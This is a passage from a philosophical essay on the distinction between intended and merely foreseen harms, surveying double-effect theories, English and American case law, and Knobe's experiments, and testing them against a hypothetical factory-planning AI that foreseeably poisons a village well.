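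Bennett half-heartedly suggested another standard, which Delaney quotes. Under it, a harm is tightly bound to a means if ordinary people would find it inconceivable to have the means without the harm. We can imagine bombs accurate enough to spare the neighbours, but not a way of restoring somebody who has been burnt to a cinder. Delaney complains that he can follow Bennett's examples but does not know how to apply the standard to new ones. The standard seems to give the opposite verdict to FitzPatrick's in the solvent version, since we can easily imagine a solvent that clears pipes and is safe to drink.

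Chappell (2013), in *What have I done?*, rejects any metaphysics of closeness and relies on our ordinary shared understanding of what counts as doing a given action. An advantage of this approach is that what an agent intends does not depend simply on how finely it models its actions. People would not accept that someone who blew up a man merely moved some matter, however the agent represented the act. But our shared understanding was formed on human acts and may not cover unfamiliar ones.

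### Tying intentions together

Hills (2007), in *Intentions, Foreseen Consequences and the Doctrine of Double Effect*, argues that nobody needs to recast the doctrine, because Bratman's conception of intention already separates what an agent intends from what it merely foresees. Her example of a shopper who foresees wearing down the car's tyres is much like Bratman's runner, and his marks handle it well. The cave is harder, because the explorers do not look for ways to kill the man and would be delighted if they could pull him out alive a moment before the explosion. The marks alone seem to support the narrow description, so someone who uses them to condemn the explorers needs a further reason for including the death in the plan.

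Delaney supplied one in 2006, arguing that when a harm is close enough to a means, the agent intends both. Either the explorers have a single complex intention, to blow the man up and kill him, or they have two intentions that a rational person could not hold separately. Delaney prefers the second version, on which killing the man becomes an end in itself, though an unwelcome one. He admits that this is awkward, because people do not normally pursue as an end something they wish they could avoid. He does not try to define closeness, and relies on Foot's idea that we can feel when two effects are too close to separate.

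He also extended the proposal to what he called targeting. Suppose a pilot finds a hidden weapons store by aiming at the civilians near it, whose movements show where it is. Tuna fishermen do something similar when they cast nets over dolphins because tuna swim beneath them. Delaney thought it reasonable to say that the pilot and the fishermen intend the deaths, though they would prefer to avoid them.

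Delaney (2015), in *The Doctrine of Double Effect*, concedes that his earlier reply counts too many harms as intended. It drew on Wilfrid Sellars's idea that a complex intention includes an expected harm when the harm is a strong reason not to act. But civilian deaths are always a strong reason not to drop a bomb, so even the ordinary strategic bomber would intend them. The original factory system would intend to poison the well for the same reason, and the reply would lead back to the package argument. Delaney now calls the closeness problem "technically intractable" and thinks that people will have to decide hard cases by judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on double effect also says that no clear resolution has emerged.

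### Quinn's shift to involving the victim

Warren Quinn tried to avoid the problem by changing what the doctrine is about. He asks whether the agent deliberately involves people in something to further its purpose through their involvement, and they are harmed as a result. He calls this direct agency. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the harm itself need not be useful to the agent, or especially close to anything that is. The bomber who needs people to look dead uses those people, and the explorers do something to the man in the cave for what it will achieve, so both are direct agents even if they deny intending anyone's death.

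In the solvent version of the factory case, the system uses the groundwater but not the villagers, so its agency is indirect. Suppose instead that the factory wants the village's land, and the system contaminates the well so that the villagers will leave. Under Quinn's principle, its agency is then direct because the plan works by doing something to the villagers, even if it requires only that they leave and not that they fall ill.

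The principle also covers some acts that most people admire. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to shield his comrades deliberately involves himself in something harmful. Shelly Kagan points out that if someone shoved another soldier onto the grenade, we would say the shover intended the harm as a means. Heroic shielding is a traditional example of harm as a mere side effect, but on Quinn's approach it looks like direct agency. Quinn can still allow the soldier's act, because he holds only that direct agency needs a greater benefit to justify it, not that it is always wrong. But he can't use the traditional explanation of why the act is allowed.

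FitzPatrick argues that Quinn's view has shortcomings that only some notion of closeness can repair. Even if FitzPatrick is mistaken, Quinn's principle does not determine which harms an agent intends, though it may be a better guide to which harms are hardest to justify. A system could be a direct agent in Quinn's sense without intending anyone's illness.

### Acting because an effect will occur

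Frances Kamm argues in *Intricate Ethics* (2007) that some effects fall between those an agent acts for and those that give it no reason to act. Liao (2008), in *The Loop Case and Kamm's Doctrine of Triple Effect*, describes her example of a host who gives a party to have fun. The party will leave a big mess, and the host would not give it if that meant cleaning up alone. But the guests will feel indebted and help. The host therefore gives the party *because* the guests will feel indebted, in the sense that this belief keeps the mess from being a decisive objection. Kamm denies that the host gives it *in order that* they feel indebted.

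If Kamm is right, we cannot show that an agent intended an effect merely by showing that the agent would not have acted without that effect. The failure test is also open to doubt. If the guests all went home early, the host would have had the fun but might well consider the evening a partial failure. Duff would probably say that the host's aim was to have fun without being left with the mess, just as he says that a murderer may aim to kill without being caught. The guests' help then looks like a means to part of that aim. Kamm would say that dealing with an objection to a goal is different from pursuing the goal.

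Kamm uses the distinction to explain a trolley case devised by Judith Jarvis Thomson. A trolley is heading for five people, and someone can divert it onto a side track where one person is sitting. The side track loops back towards the five, so they will survive only if the trolley hits the one and stops. Thomson thought it permissible to turn the trolley, even though whoever did so would seem to intend to hit the one. Kamm replies that the person turning the trolley wants to remove the original threat to the five and acts because the one will be hit, but does not intend that he be hit. She appeals to Bratman's marks of intention, arguing that the person turning the trolley need not look for ways of hitting the one, need not give the trolley an extra push if it seems likely to miss him, and could consistently try to rescue him.

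Liao finds this division of the agent's aims implausible. A trolley that hits the five from behind is as deadly as one that hits them from the front, so the agent's aim must be to stop it from hitting them at all. He also thinks that Bratman's marks, as Kamm uses them, exclude obvious cases of intending. At a party, a man's mortal enemy asks him to pass a tray of nuts. The man realises that his enemy is deathly allergic to them and passes the tray in order to kill him. He did not search for a way to kill his enemy, and he may not want to try again if the enemy declines the nuts, but he clearly intends to kill him.

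This weakens the marks as evidence about the factory system, since an agent can intend a result without searching or persisting. It does not affect the failure test in the same way. If the enemy leaves the nuts alone, the man has failed to do what he passed them for, but the factory plan would succeed completely even if the well stayed clean.

Suppose, though, that the plan also produces foul fumes. The villagers' complaints would lead to fines, which would make the system rank the plan below a cleaner one. But the system predicts that the poisoned well will drive the villagers away before they can complain, so it still ranks the plan first. It would not have chosen this plan if it had expected the well to stay clean. By the failure test, the poisoning looks intended, because without it the plan would have gone partly wrong. Kamm could reply that the system acts because the well will be poisoned,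 but in order to make the goods.

Liao doubts that the distinction would matter morally even if it held. He describes someone who invites a rich friend to an expensive restaurant to enjoy his company, but who would not go if he didn't expect the friend to insist on paying. The host doesn't invite his friend in order to get a free meal, but he is still taking advantage of him. A system that counted on the poisoned well to empty the village would be relying on the villagers' misfortune in much the same way, though the villagers, unlike the friend, would get nothing in return.

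## Views on which an agent chooses the whole package without intending every part

Philosophers who reject the package argument disagree about where it goes wrong. Some deny that a clear-headed agent decides on every effect it has seriously considered. Others accept that it does, but deny that a rational agent intends everything it decides on. These philosophers were writing about people, and they might not accept the results of extending their views to the factory system.

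### Keeping side effects out of the decision

Harman rejects the first premise. As Rozeboom reports his view, a decision should, as far as possible, include only an end and a straightforward way of reaching it. A person who notices an important side effect while deliberating can keep track of it with a belief. Including it in the decision as well would use up limited mental resources for no benefit. On this view, Ben decides to pump the gas and merely believes that the family will die.

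Rozeboom objects that efficiency isn't all that matters in a decision. A decision should also settle what to do, and the father's decision to go to the interview didn't. If Rozeboom is right, Harman can keep decisions small only by giving up the idea that they properly conclude deliberation.

Harman's argument also seems to depend on how limited the agent is. The factory system has already predicted the poisoning and stored the prediction, so recording it again as something decided on would take almost no effort. Harman could reply that a useless record is still useless when it takes no effort to make. That reply would be enough to defeat the premise that every clear-headed agent decides on such effects. But it wouldn't establish whether the factory system leaves the poisoning out of its decision, because a designer could build the system either way.

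A better reason for leaving the poisoning out of what the system intends has little to do with computation. Harman accepts that people intend what they decide on, and an agent that intends an effect has to protect it. A system that intended to poison the well would have to turn down a free filter, even though by its own ranking it has nothing to lose by accepting one. This reason also gets weaker as prediction improves, because a system that is certain nobody will offer it a filter gives up very little by committing itself to refuse one.

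Stewart Goetz also rejects the first premise, but for a reason that does not depend on the agent's limits. According to Rozeboom, Goetz holds that a decision includes only the features of an act that the agent thinks count in its favour, since only those features can explain why the agent chose it. The deaths counted against pumping, so Ben's decision did not include them. Rozeboom thinks this gives Goetz an answer to Sarah Paul, who argued that there is no principled way to separate the considered effects that belong to a person's decision from those the person merely believes will happen.

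Rozeboom's objection to Harman also applies to Goetz, because a decision that leaves out all the drawbacks cannot reconcile the agent to them. Another problem with Goetz's view is that it allows *good* side effects to be part of the decision. Suppose an employer counted the new jobs in favour of opening a factory, but would have opened it for the cheap labour alone. On Goetz's principle, the jobs may be part of what the employer decided on. Goetz also defends a principle very close to the second premise, so he seems committed to saying that the employer intended to create the jobs.

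On Goetz's view, the factory system did not decide on the poisoning of the well, however much computing power it had, because the poisoning either lowered the plan's score or made no difference to it. But on this view, a system that scores thousands of predicted effects would decide on every one that added a fraction of a point, including many that could not have changed its choice.

### Bratman's filter

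Bratman keeps the first premise and rejects the second. He thinks we choose between whole scenarios, but that choosing one does not commit us to pursuing each part of it.

According to Bratman, some parts of a chosen scenario stay out of the agent's intentions because people have standing policies about how to live, and some of these policies are incompatible with intending certain effects. If Ben has a policy against killing innocent people, he can decide on a scenario in which the family dies, but the policy keeps him from intending their deaths.

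Rozeboom has two objections. The first is that Bratman's account does not guarantee any connection between what a person decides and what the person intends. Bratman has not ruled out that a rational person with a true belief about the whole scenario could intend an end and the means to it while deciding only on some pleasant side effect.

The second objection is more damaging. An agent without a relevant policy has no basis for excluding an effect from its intentions, so it might as well intend the whole scenario. Harman's appeal to efficiency would not help, because the agent is already considering the whole scenario and picking out a part would take extra effort. Yet people seem able to leave side effects out of their intentions whether or not they have a policy about them.

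Peet adds two more objections in *Contrastive Intentions*. First, a person can rationally keep a policy of wearing a seat belt while going without one in special circumstances. Perhaps Ben is likewise making an exception to his policy against killing, in which case the policy does not stop him from intending the deaths. Second, if he is not making an exception, he is knowingly killing people despite his policy, and it is not clear that leaving the deaths out of his intention makes him any more consistent.

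Near-perfect foresight strengthens Rozeboom's second objection. Suppose the factory system's only relevant policy is against poisoning people. Bratman's filter would remove the poisoned well from the system's intentions but leave in the worn tyres and the muddy patch by the gate. The filter thus removes the effects that matter most to the agent and keeps thousands that it doesn't care about. A system with no policies would intend everything in the scenario, including the poisoning.

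It is also unclear what would count as such a policy in a machine. Designers might forbid any plan that poisons a well, but then the system would never choose the plan. They might instead subtract points for poisoning, but that would only lower the plan's ranking. Bratman's filter has to let the agent choose the plan while preventing it from intending one of the effects. The closest equivalent is perhaps a rule about what the system may adopt as a goal. The rule would forbid the system to search for ways to poison wells or to use a poisoned well as a step in a plan, but would allow plans that poison a well as a side effect.

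Engineers could build a rule like that into a system that plans by setting itself goals and subgoals, but it is unclear whether the rule would be a policy in Bratman's sense. Rozeboom notes that in Bratman's later work, policies of this kind help to make someone the same agent over time, which is why a person can't drop one whenever it gets in the way. An engineer, by contrast, could delete the machine's rule overnight. Bratman is cautious about generalizing between people and machines. He defends one theory of when "planning agents like us" should stick to their intentions, and conjectures that another may suit the design of an AI planner with limited resources.

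### Attaching an end to each option

Rozeboom also rejects the second premise, but he tries to explain why even an agent with no special policies has intentions narrower than its decisions. His explanation starts with the stage before the agent decides.

Suppose a woman is considering asking her supervisor for the Fourth of July off so that she can watch her son march in a parade. Before she can weigh this option, she has to think of it as serving some end, because many of the reasons for and against an act depend on its purpose. She may notice, and even be glad, that the request would also distract the supervisor from her colleagues' poor work. But seeing the parade is the end she has attached to the option, and the distraction is only a welcome side effect.

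Rozeboom argues that attaching an end to an option involves a conditional intention. For example, a woman considering whether to ask for the day off to see a parade intends to ask in order to see the parade, if she decides to ask. As evidence, Rozeboom supposes that she must ask in person by five o'clock, that it is now three, and that the journey takes two hours. She must either set out now or stop deliberating. It would be irrational to stay at home and keep the question open, and Rozeboom thinks this is because she already has a limited kind of intention.

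Once she decides to ask, the condition is met, and she simply intends to ask for the day off in order to see the parade. Her decision covers more, because it must reconcile her to the drawbacks she considered. So what she decides and what she intends always overlap but are seldom the same. Ben likewise decides on a scenario that includes the deaths, but he intends only to pump the gas in order to get the money.

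*Intention and Prediction in Means End Reasoning* (2020) defends a related idea, that instrumental reason directs people to take the means for the sake of the end, rather than to perform self-contained acts that they might equally have chosen for other reasons. If that is right, the end is part of the option from the start.

The drawback of Rozeboom's view is that practical reasoning concludes in decisions rather than intentions. Intentions are among the products of a decision, and they guide what the agent does next. Peet calls this "a bitter pill to swallow". He also doubts Rozeboom's explanation of why the conditional intentions don't grow to include side effects. Rozeboom says this would take extra mental effort, but Peet suspects that accepting a side effect takes about as much effort as intending it. Rozeboom has an answer to this second point, which is that someone who intends an effect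 must watch for evidence that it requires further steps, while someone who merely accepts the effect need not.

That answer works less well for the factory system, which is certain that running the plan will poison the well and so has no further steps to watch for. Like Harman's, this argument from economy carries little weight when the agent has spare computing power and hardly any uncertainty. But Rozeboom's view depends on the argument less than Harman's does. On Rozeboom's account, an effect is not part of the intention unless something makes it part, and spare computing power would not give the system a reason to include the poisoning.

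A more serious difficulty is that the system may not attach ends to its options at all. Some planning programs start from a target, such as a thousand tonnes of goods, and work backwards to the steps that would achieve it. Every candidate plan in such a program has an end before the program compares it with the others, and poisoning the well is not part of that end. Another program might generate possible actions without any target, predict everything that each would cause, and score the results. Nothing in this program corresponds to the woman's thought that the request is *for* seeing the parade. Rozeboom would then need another way to identify the system's ends, or would have to accept that the system does not deliberate in his sense.

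### Intending the whole without aiming at each part

One can accept that agents intend what they decide on and still resist the conclusion that they intend every consequence they foresee. On this view, someone who intends a whole need not intend each part separately. Chisholm's position on the hunter and the king is close to this, and Roughley defends a version of it in *The Double Failure of 'Double Effect'*. In his example, Gill drinks a number of gins to get drunk, knowing that she risks an awful hangover. She chooses and intends the combination of being drunk and risking a hangover, but she aims only at being drunk, because that is the part she takes to justify her choice, and she accepts the risk of a hangover.

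Bratman argued that a bomber who attacks a munitions depot does not intend the nearby children's deaths even as part of a package, since he would not try to kill them if he could destroy the depot without doing so. Roughley replies that the bomber intends the package only because he believes its parts are inseparable, so he could drop that intention if they became separable.

Roughley also points out that other attitudes work the same way. Polly hopes that a party will win an election abroad because its economic policy seems most likely to end the country's poverty. She expects the party to bring in repressive measures and still prefers that it win, but nobody would say that she hopes for the repression. Even if she were certain of the victory and looking forward to it, she would not be looking forward to the repression.

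On this view, the factory system intends a package that contains both the goods and the poisoned well, but it aims only at the goods. Better prediction makes the package bigger without giving the system more aims. A drawback is that the package argument's conclusion is still partly true, since the system does intend something that has the poisoning as a part. Someone who finds it wrong to say that Ben intended the deaths may object almost as much to saying that he intended the money and the deaths together.

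Roughley's view also depends on there being a fact about which part of the package justified the choice. It is less clear that there is such a fact in a case from Russell's *Intended and Foreseen Unavoidable Consequences* (2018). A bomber knows that her bomb will destroy a munitions factory and kill twenty civilians. Either result would end the war, the first by disabling the enemy and the second by terrorising them, and she values the two routes equally. Russell thinks she might still have intended to end the war by one route and not the other, but that we could not discover which from her beliefs or her weighing of costs and benefits, because these would be the same either way.

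Russell also thinks the case causes trouble for accounts like Bratman's, which explain intending as a commitment to follow through. The bomber committed herself to the bombing knowing it would have both results, so she may seem to have committed herself to both. Bratman's supporters can reply that she would have rethought her plan if one result had failed to occur, but not if the other had. Russell answers that such a commitment is not enough for intending a result, because it might bring the result about by accident, for instance by making her so nervous that her hand jerks and releases the bomb. He proposes that she intends the result she brings about by exercising her knowledge of how to bring it about.

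Ties like this one should be more common for a near-perfect predictor than for people, because a person usually thinks of one way a plan will work, while the predictor foresees all of them. If the factory plan would have secured its profits through either of two effects, we could not tell from the forecast and the score which effect the system was acting for. This need not change the verdict on the well, since in the original case the poisoning does not help production in any way.

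### Intending one thing rather than another

Peet keeps both premises. He thinks the argument seems to prove too much because philosophers have misunderstood the structure of intention, which they usually treat as a relation between an agent and an act. In *Contrastive Intentions*, he argues that intention can also involve an alternative, so that a person intends to do one thing *rather than* another.

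Ben intends to kill the family rather than stop pumping, but he does not intend to kill them rather than let them live, because he would happily keep pumping and let them live if he could. Peet compares this with partly answering a question of fact. A television viewer may be able to tell that the man on screen is George Bush rather than Janet Jackson, but not that he is Bush rather than Will Ferrell, a comedian known for impersonating Bush. Similarly, Ben has settled whether to kill the family against only one alternative, which is to stop pumping.

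An unqualified or "all-out" intention to do something is an intention to do it rather than not do it. When we ask whether Ben intended to kill the family, we usually mean an all-out intention, which he did not have. The premises of the package argument do not require such an intention. By the first premise, Ben decides to kill the family rather than stop pumping, and by the second, he intends to do so rather than stop pumping.

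Peet's account can also defend the simple view against Bratman's example of the linked video games. The player cannot rationally have all-out intentions to hit both targets, but he can intend to hit the first rather than neither, and also intend to hit the second rather than neither. When he hits the first, he does something he intended in this limited sense.

One worry is that these states are not really intentions, since Ben's neither makes him try to kill anyone nor rules out options on which the family survives. Peet says this is mainly a question about the word. Someone who reserves "intention" for the all-out kind can call the other state something else, but the premises of the package argument would then be strictly false, though nearly true.

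A critic might also say that Ben has only a conditional intention to kill the family if the only alternative is to stop. Peet replies that when the condition of a conditional intention is met, it normally produces an all-out intention, but Ben acts without ever forming one. He admits he has not ruled out every version of this analysis, and thinks it would not be a disaster if one succeeded.

The most pressing question is what a contrastive intention does that a belief about side effects could not. Peet answers that it gives Ben a practical problem. He needs to bring himself to go through with killing the family, perhaps by looking away or thinking about the money, even though he doesn't need to find a way to kill them. His resolve to kill them rather than stop can help him do this. To show that a belief doesn't create the problem, Peet changes the case so that Ben expects the family to smell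 the gas and escape, but resolves to keep pumping if they stay. Ben then faces much the same problem without believing that they will die. The change isn't decisive, because Ben still believes that they *might* die, and that belief could be what troubles him.

The answer is even weaker for the factory system. A near-perfect predictor is seldom in Ben's position in the revised case, because it nearly always knows whether the harm will occur. It may also have no scruples to overcome. Peet allows that side effects can raise other obstacles. If the poisoning attracted inspectors, for example, the system would have to plan around them. The original factory case has no such obstacles, so an intention to poison the well rather than run a cleaner plan would serve only to record which plan the system chose.

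### When the agent ranks every alternative

Peet compares intending one thing rather than another to ranking it higher, and describes an all-out intention as ranking an act above all its alternatives. Because people don't rank every alternative, he suggests that we might count only the realistic or relevant ones, or say that people divide the possibilities coarsely, into doing the thing and not doing it. The factory system can rank every plan open to it, so it is a useful test of the comparison.

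Suppose the chosen plan produces goods worth 10 points and loses 3 for the poisoned well, for a total of 7. The best plan that leaves the well clean produces goods worth 6. The system therefore ranks the poisoning plan above every clean plan. If only realistic alternatives count, the system seems to have an all-out intention to poison the well, which is the conclusion Peet wanted to avoid.

Ben escapes this result more easily because he can't be sure what the family will do. They might leave the house, and he would not stop them. He therefore has a realistic alternative in which he gets his money and nobody dies, and he prefers it to killing them. The factory system has no such alternative because it is certain that its plan will poison the well. Better prediction would then turn a limited intention into an all-out one, even though the system's attitude to the villagers had not changed.

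The best way to avoid this is to count alternatives that the agent could rank but cannot bring about. Full production with a clean well would score 10 rather than 7, so the system does not intend to poison the well rather than leave it clean. If the scoring formula ignored the well, the two outcomes would tie at 10, and the system would still not rank the poisoning higher. This fits Peet's treatment of Ben, because Peet asks what Ben would do if he could keep pumping and let the family live. It fits less well with Peet's description of contrastive intentions as choices between outcomes the agent views as possible.

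On Peet's view, an intention requires commitment as well as a ranking. The system may rank its second-best plan above its third-best, but it has not committed to either, so it does not intend to run one rather than the other. It has committed to the plan that poisons the well, so it intends to poison the well rather than run any of the plans it rejected.

Those contrasts can reveal much about the choice. Suppose the formula ignores the well and a clean plan would have produced goods worth 9.9. The system then intends to poison the well rather than give up one per cent of its output. If the only clean plan had been to close the factory, it would have intended to poison the well rather than produce nothing.

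## The view that foresight is enough for responsibility, intended or not

Few people would excuse Ben, whichever account of his intentions is right, because he knew that the family would die and kept pumping for the money. Some philosophers and lawyers therefore think that intent matters less than it seems, because agents are responsible for the harms they foresee whether or not they intend them.

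### Why an agent answers for effects it did not act for

On Duff's account, agents must answer for the effects they acted to bring about and for the expected effects that were reasons against acting. They should be able to say why the effects they aimed at were worth bringing about. If they expected a harm and went ahead, they should be able to show that they had better reasons to act, and saying that they weren't aiming at the harm does not show this.

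People can disagree about which effects count against an act, as Duff's examiner and the critic do about the student's career, but the law settles some of these disputes in advance. If it forbids indecent exposure, people who swim naked in full view of others cannot defend themselves in court by arguing that the onlookers' disgust is the onlookers' own problem.

On Duff's account, a factory system that subtracts points for a poisoned well and one whose scoring formula ignores the well both have to answer for the poisoning, if such systems can answer for anything. Both expected it, and it was a reason against the plan whether or not the designers put it in the formula. Duff's account thus avoids an awkward feature of the package argument, which seemed to apply only to the first system.

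An agent's role can narrow what it has to answer for. A gunsmith who sells a gun knowing that the customer will use it in a crime has to answer for helping with the crime. Duff discusses an English judge's view that someone who returns a gun to its legal owner, knowing the same thing, does not have to answer for this. Duff thinks that Ahlers, the German consul in Sunderland in 1914, could perhaps have said something similar. After war broke out, Ahlers helped German men of military age get home, knowing that this would help the German war effort. But he insisted that he was only doing his legal duty as consul, and Duff suggests that this duty also required him to ignore the effect on the war.

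A defender of the factory system could likewise say that its job is to make goods and that groundwater is somebody else's concern. This would be hard to sustain, because running a factory does not require anyone to disregard poisoned wells. But it is the right kind of defence, because it concerns the system's duties. Its success does not depend on how accurately the system predicted the poisoning or whether the poisoning was its aim.

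### What double effect requires of someone who foresees a harm

One might expect defenders of double effect to disagree, since they think it matters greatly whether a harm was intended. But they do not treat "merely foreseen" as an excuse by itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a traditional statement by Joseph Mangan, on which a person may do something with a good and a bad effect only if four conditions hold:

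- The action is good in itself, or at least indifferent.
- The person intends the good effect and not the bad one.
- The bad effect is not the means of producing the good one.
- There is a proportionately grave reason for permitting the bad effect.

An agent who did not intend a harm can still fail the last of these conditions. Thomas Aquinas, whom the entry credits with introducing the principle, set a similar requirement. He thought a man could lawfully kill an attacker if he intended only to save his own life, but not if he used more violence than he needed.

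The entry suggests another condition, that agents try to minimise the harm they foresee and consider less harmful alternatives. Someone who regrets a harm should be disposed to do this anyway. In his 1977 work on war, Michael Walzer went further and argued that agents must be willing to take more risk or give up some of the benefit to reduce the harm. For example, a tactical bomber who could spare civilians by flying lower might have to accept a greater chance of being shot down.

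Whether the factory system meets Walzer's condition depends on its scoring formula. If the formula subtracts 3 points for a poisoned well, the system will give up as many as 3 points' worth of goods to keep the well clean, and the remaining question is whether that is enough for a village's drinking water. If the formula ignores the well, the system will give up nothing to protect it, so it fails Walzer's condition even if no cleaner plan exists. In the version where a clean plan would have produced 99 per cent of the goods, it also fails the test of proportion on almost any view.

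*Plans and their Accomplishment* describes the principle as giving an agent that meets all the conditions a complete defence against the charge that an action was wrong because of the harm in question. Its example is a manufacturer who makes a rubella vaccine, knowing that a few patients will die of side effects. If the conditions hold, the deaths do not make it wrong to produce the vaccine, though producing it might be wrong for another reason, such as a broken promise. In J. L. Austin's terms, this defence is a justification rather than an excuse. The factory system's defenders could not justify its action merely by showing that the system was not aiming at the well.

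Some critics think that these further conditions make the principle unnecessary. Nancy Davis and Alison McIntyre, whose work the Stanford entry cites, argue that "proportionate reason" is too vague to decide cases, and that the justification comes entirely from the more specific principles we use to decide them. In tactical bombing, for example, the rules of humanitarian law published by the International Committee of the Red Cross require attackers to take constant care to spare civilians, to give effective warning unless circumstances do not permit it, and to move civilians under their control away from military targets where feasible. The entry points out that philosophers who use the bomber as an example never mention a duty to warn anyone. The factory case also leaves out any warning, though it would matter a good deal whether the system had told the villagers to stop drinking the water.

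### How courts treat a harm the defendant was sure of

English judges have had to decide whether someone who is sure of causing death, but does not want to, has the intention that murder requires. In *Nedrick* (1986), a man poured paraffin through the front door of a house and set it alight, killing a child. The Court of Appeal said that in such cases a jury may not *infer* intention unless it is sure that death or serious injury was a virtual certainty, barring some unforeseen intervention, and that the defendant realised this.

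The leading case is now the House of Lords' *Regina v. Woollin* (1998). Woollin lost his temper and threw his three-month-old son onto a hard surface, fracturing the child's skull and killing him. The prosecution accepted that he had not wanted to injure the baby seriously. The trial judge told the jury that it could find intention if Woollin had realised there was a "substantial risk" of serious injury. The House of Lords held that this direction blurred the line between intention and recklessness, and it replaced the murder conviction with one for manslaughter. It approved the virtual certainty test but changed "infer" to "find".

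It is unclear whether this test treats foresight as a *kind* of intention or only as *evidence* of it. The word "infer" suggests evidence, since we infer one thing from another. But Lord Steyn, who gave the main judgment in *Woollin*, wrote that under the *Nedrick* direction "a result foreseen as virtually certain is an intended result". That sounds like Bentham's oblique intention. Yet the direction he approved only limits when a jury may find intention. It does not require a jury to find intention whenever the defendant was certain, and Lord Steyn added that the decision is for the jury on all the evidence.

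The Court of Appeal took the second reading in 2003, in a case where the defendants had thrown a youth from a bridge into a river. It held that the trial judge had gone too far by turning a rule of evidence into a rule of law, although this had caused no injustice. On that reading, a jury that believed Duff's version of Barrett, who was certain his bomb would kill people, could, but need not, find that he intended to kill them.

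This gives juries some room in hard cases but no clear account of what they would be finding. If foresight is only evidence, it should be evidence of something else, such as a purpose. But Barrett's certainty about the deaths is very weak evidence of his purpose, because he would have been just as certain whether he was aiming at the neighbours or only at the wall. Duff's distinction gives the jury a clearer question. He thinks a person who is sure of causing death kills intentionally, and that this should be enough for murder even if they did not intend to kill.

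Whether a defendant who foresaw death also intended it could soon make more difference to his sentence. In England and Wales, someone who kills while intending to cause serious injury currently commits murder and receives a mandatory life sentence. The Law Commission's *Homicide Offences Summary of the Consultation Paper* (2026) provisionally proposes to keep the mandatory sentence only for people who intended to kill. If that became law, a defendant who was certain of causing death could avoid the mandatory sentence by persuading a jury that he intended serious injury but not death. The Commission, which advises on law reform, closed its consultation on 30 September 2026 and is analysing the responses.

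American tort law, which deals with compensation for injuries, takes the simpler approach of counting foresight as intention. Under the *Restatement of Torts*, the American Law Institute's influential summary of the subject, a person intends a consequence if he desires it or believes that it is substantially certain to result from what he does. In *Garratt v. Dailey* (1955), a well-known case from Washington state, a five-year-old boy moved a garden chair just before a woman sat down, and she fell and broke her hip. The state's supreme court held that he could be liable even if he had not wanted to hurt her, provided he knew with substantial certainty that she would try to sit where the chair had been.

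The third edition of the *Restatement* recommends applying this rule only when the defendant is substantially certain of harming a particular person, or someone in a small group in a limited area, such as the people who drink from one village well. It recommends this limit because a company that builds enough skyscrapers can be practically certain that some worker will be hurt, but it would be odd to say that the company injures its workers intentionally. The limit would exclude fewer harms as prediction improved, because a good enough predictor would know which worker was going to fall.

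None of this settles what intention is. A court that orders a company to pay for a poisoned well can define "intent" broadly without much harm, since its main task is to decide who bears the cost. A murder conviction also condemns the defendant, so it matters more that the word is accurate. Lord Steyn said that "intent" need not have precisely the same meaning throughout the criminal law.

### Knobe's chairman

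Joshua Knobe's experiments suggest that ordinary speakers do not use "intentionally" as a neutral description of someone's state of mind. In the best-known one, published in 2003, he gave 78 people in a Manhattan park a story about a company chairman. A vice-president tells the chairman that a new programme will increase profits and also harm the environment. The chairman answers that he doesn't care about harming the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. The company starts the programme, and the environment is harmed. Half the participants read this version, and the other half read one with "help" in place of "harm".

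Of those who read about the harm, 82 per cent said the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally. Only 23 per cent of those who read about the benefit said he had helped it intentionally. In both stories, the chairman foresees the effect on the environment and does not care about it. Knobe found a similar difference with a story about a lieutenant who sends a squad to the top of a hill and does not care what happens to the soldiers. When the order moved them into the enemy's line of fire, 77 per cent said he had put them there intentionally. When it moved them out of the line of fire, 30 per cent said he had taken them out intentionally.

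Duff's account predates the experiments and fits their results well. The chairman who knowingly helps the environment is much like Duff's employer who knowingly helps the unemployed. If calling an act intentional is partly a way of holding someone responsible for it, we should expect people to judge the chairman who helps the environment differently from the one who harms it.

The results are more troubling for double effect, which is supposed to help us judge an act by first asking whether the agent intended the harm. If people tend to call a harm intended because they already disapprove of the act, their reasoning is circular. Gilbert Harman pointed out this pattern in 1976, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which illustrates the worry with someone who turns a trolley onto a track workman to save a rare wildflower. We may be inclined to say that this person intended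 the workman's death, but not to say the same of someone who turned the trolley to save five people. Yet in both cases the death is a side effect of sending the trolley down the other track.

The worry is less serious for people who distinguish "intended" from "intentionally", as most participants in studies like these did, according to Peet. The result of the failure test is also the same for the wildflower and the five people, whatever we think of the person's priorities. The experiments are still a reason to distrust our first reactions to the factory case, which is similar to Knobe's story about harm. Most people would probably say that the system poisoned the well intentionally, but their answer would be poor evidence that it acted in order to poison the well.

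### Whether the distinction has any moral weight

Consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, often argue that it makes no moral difference whether an agent intended a harm or merely foresaw it. Duff sets out how their reasoning would apply to criminal law, though he does not accept it. On this view, the law exists to prevent harms such as death and injury, and a death is equally bad whether murder or illness causes it. It would still be unjust to punish people for harms they could not help, so we should blame them according to how much they knew and how much control they had. Someone who is certain that an act will kill, and could refrain, has as much knowledge and control as someone who kills on purpose, so the two are equally to blame.

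If responsibility depends only on knowledge and control, an agent that foresees everything and can choose among many plans is as responsible as an agent can be for whatever it causes, regardless of what it was aiming at.

Duff notes one exception that a consequentialist might allow. Someone who tries to kill and fails may be more likely to try again, and so more dangerous than someone who only foresaw a death. Intention therefore helps predict what someone will do next, but it does not make the original act any worse.

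One reply accepts the claim about responsibility but denies that the conclusion follows. Suppose the terror bomber and the tactical bomber are equally responsible for the civilians they kill. Each then has to answer for the deaths, but their answers may not be equally good. Similarly, a person can be fully responsible for both telling a lie and breaking a promise, and we would still have to ask which was worse. A consequentialist who says that only results matter can conclude that the two bombings are equally bad, since the results are the same. But that conclusion depends on the claim that only results matter, which the other side denies, and the point about responsibility adds no support.

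Duff argues that we cannot identify some harms without mentioning what somebody was trying to do. His main example is rape, because part of the harm is an attack on the victim's integrity, and only a human action could harm her in that way. He thinks murder is similar, because the victim not only dies, as she might from an illness, but dies at the hands of someone who attacked her life. A person who foresees a death without aiming at it does not attack the victim in this sense, but may show "utter indifference" to her.

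The two wrongs differ in kind, but Duff does not think one is always worse. When the harm occurs, he usually finds the two agents equally culpable. Someone who accepts his account could therefore hold that the factory system did not attack the villagers and still judge it as harshly as if it had. They might judge a system whose formula ignores the well more harshly than one whose formula gives the villagers some weight, since only the first shows complete indifference. This ranking is more natural than the one the package argument suggested.

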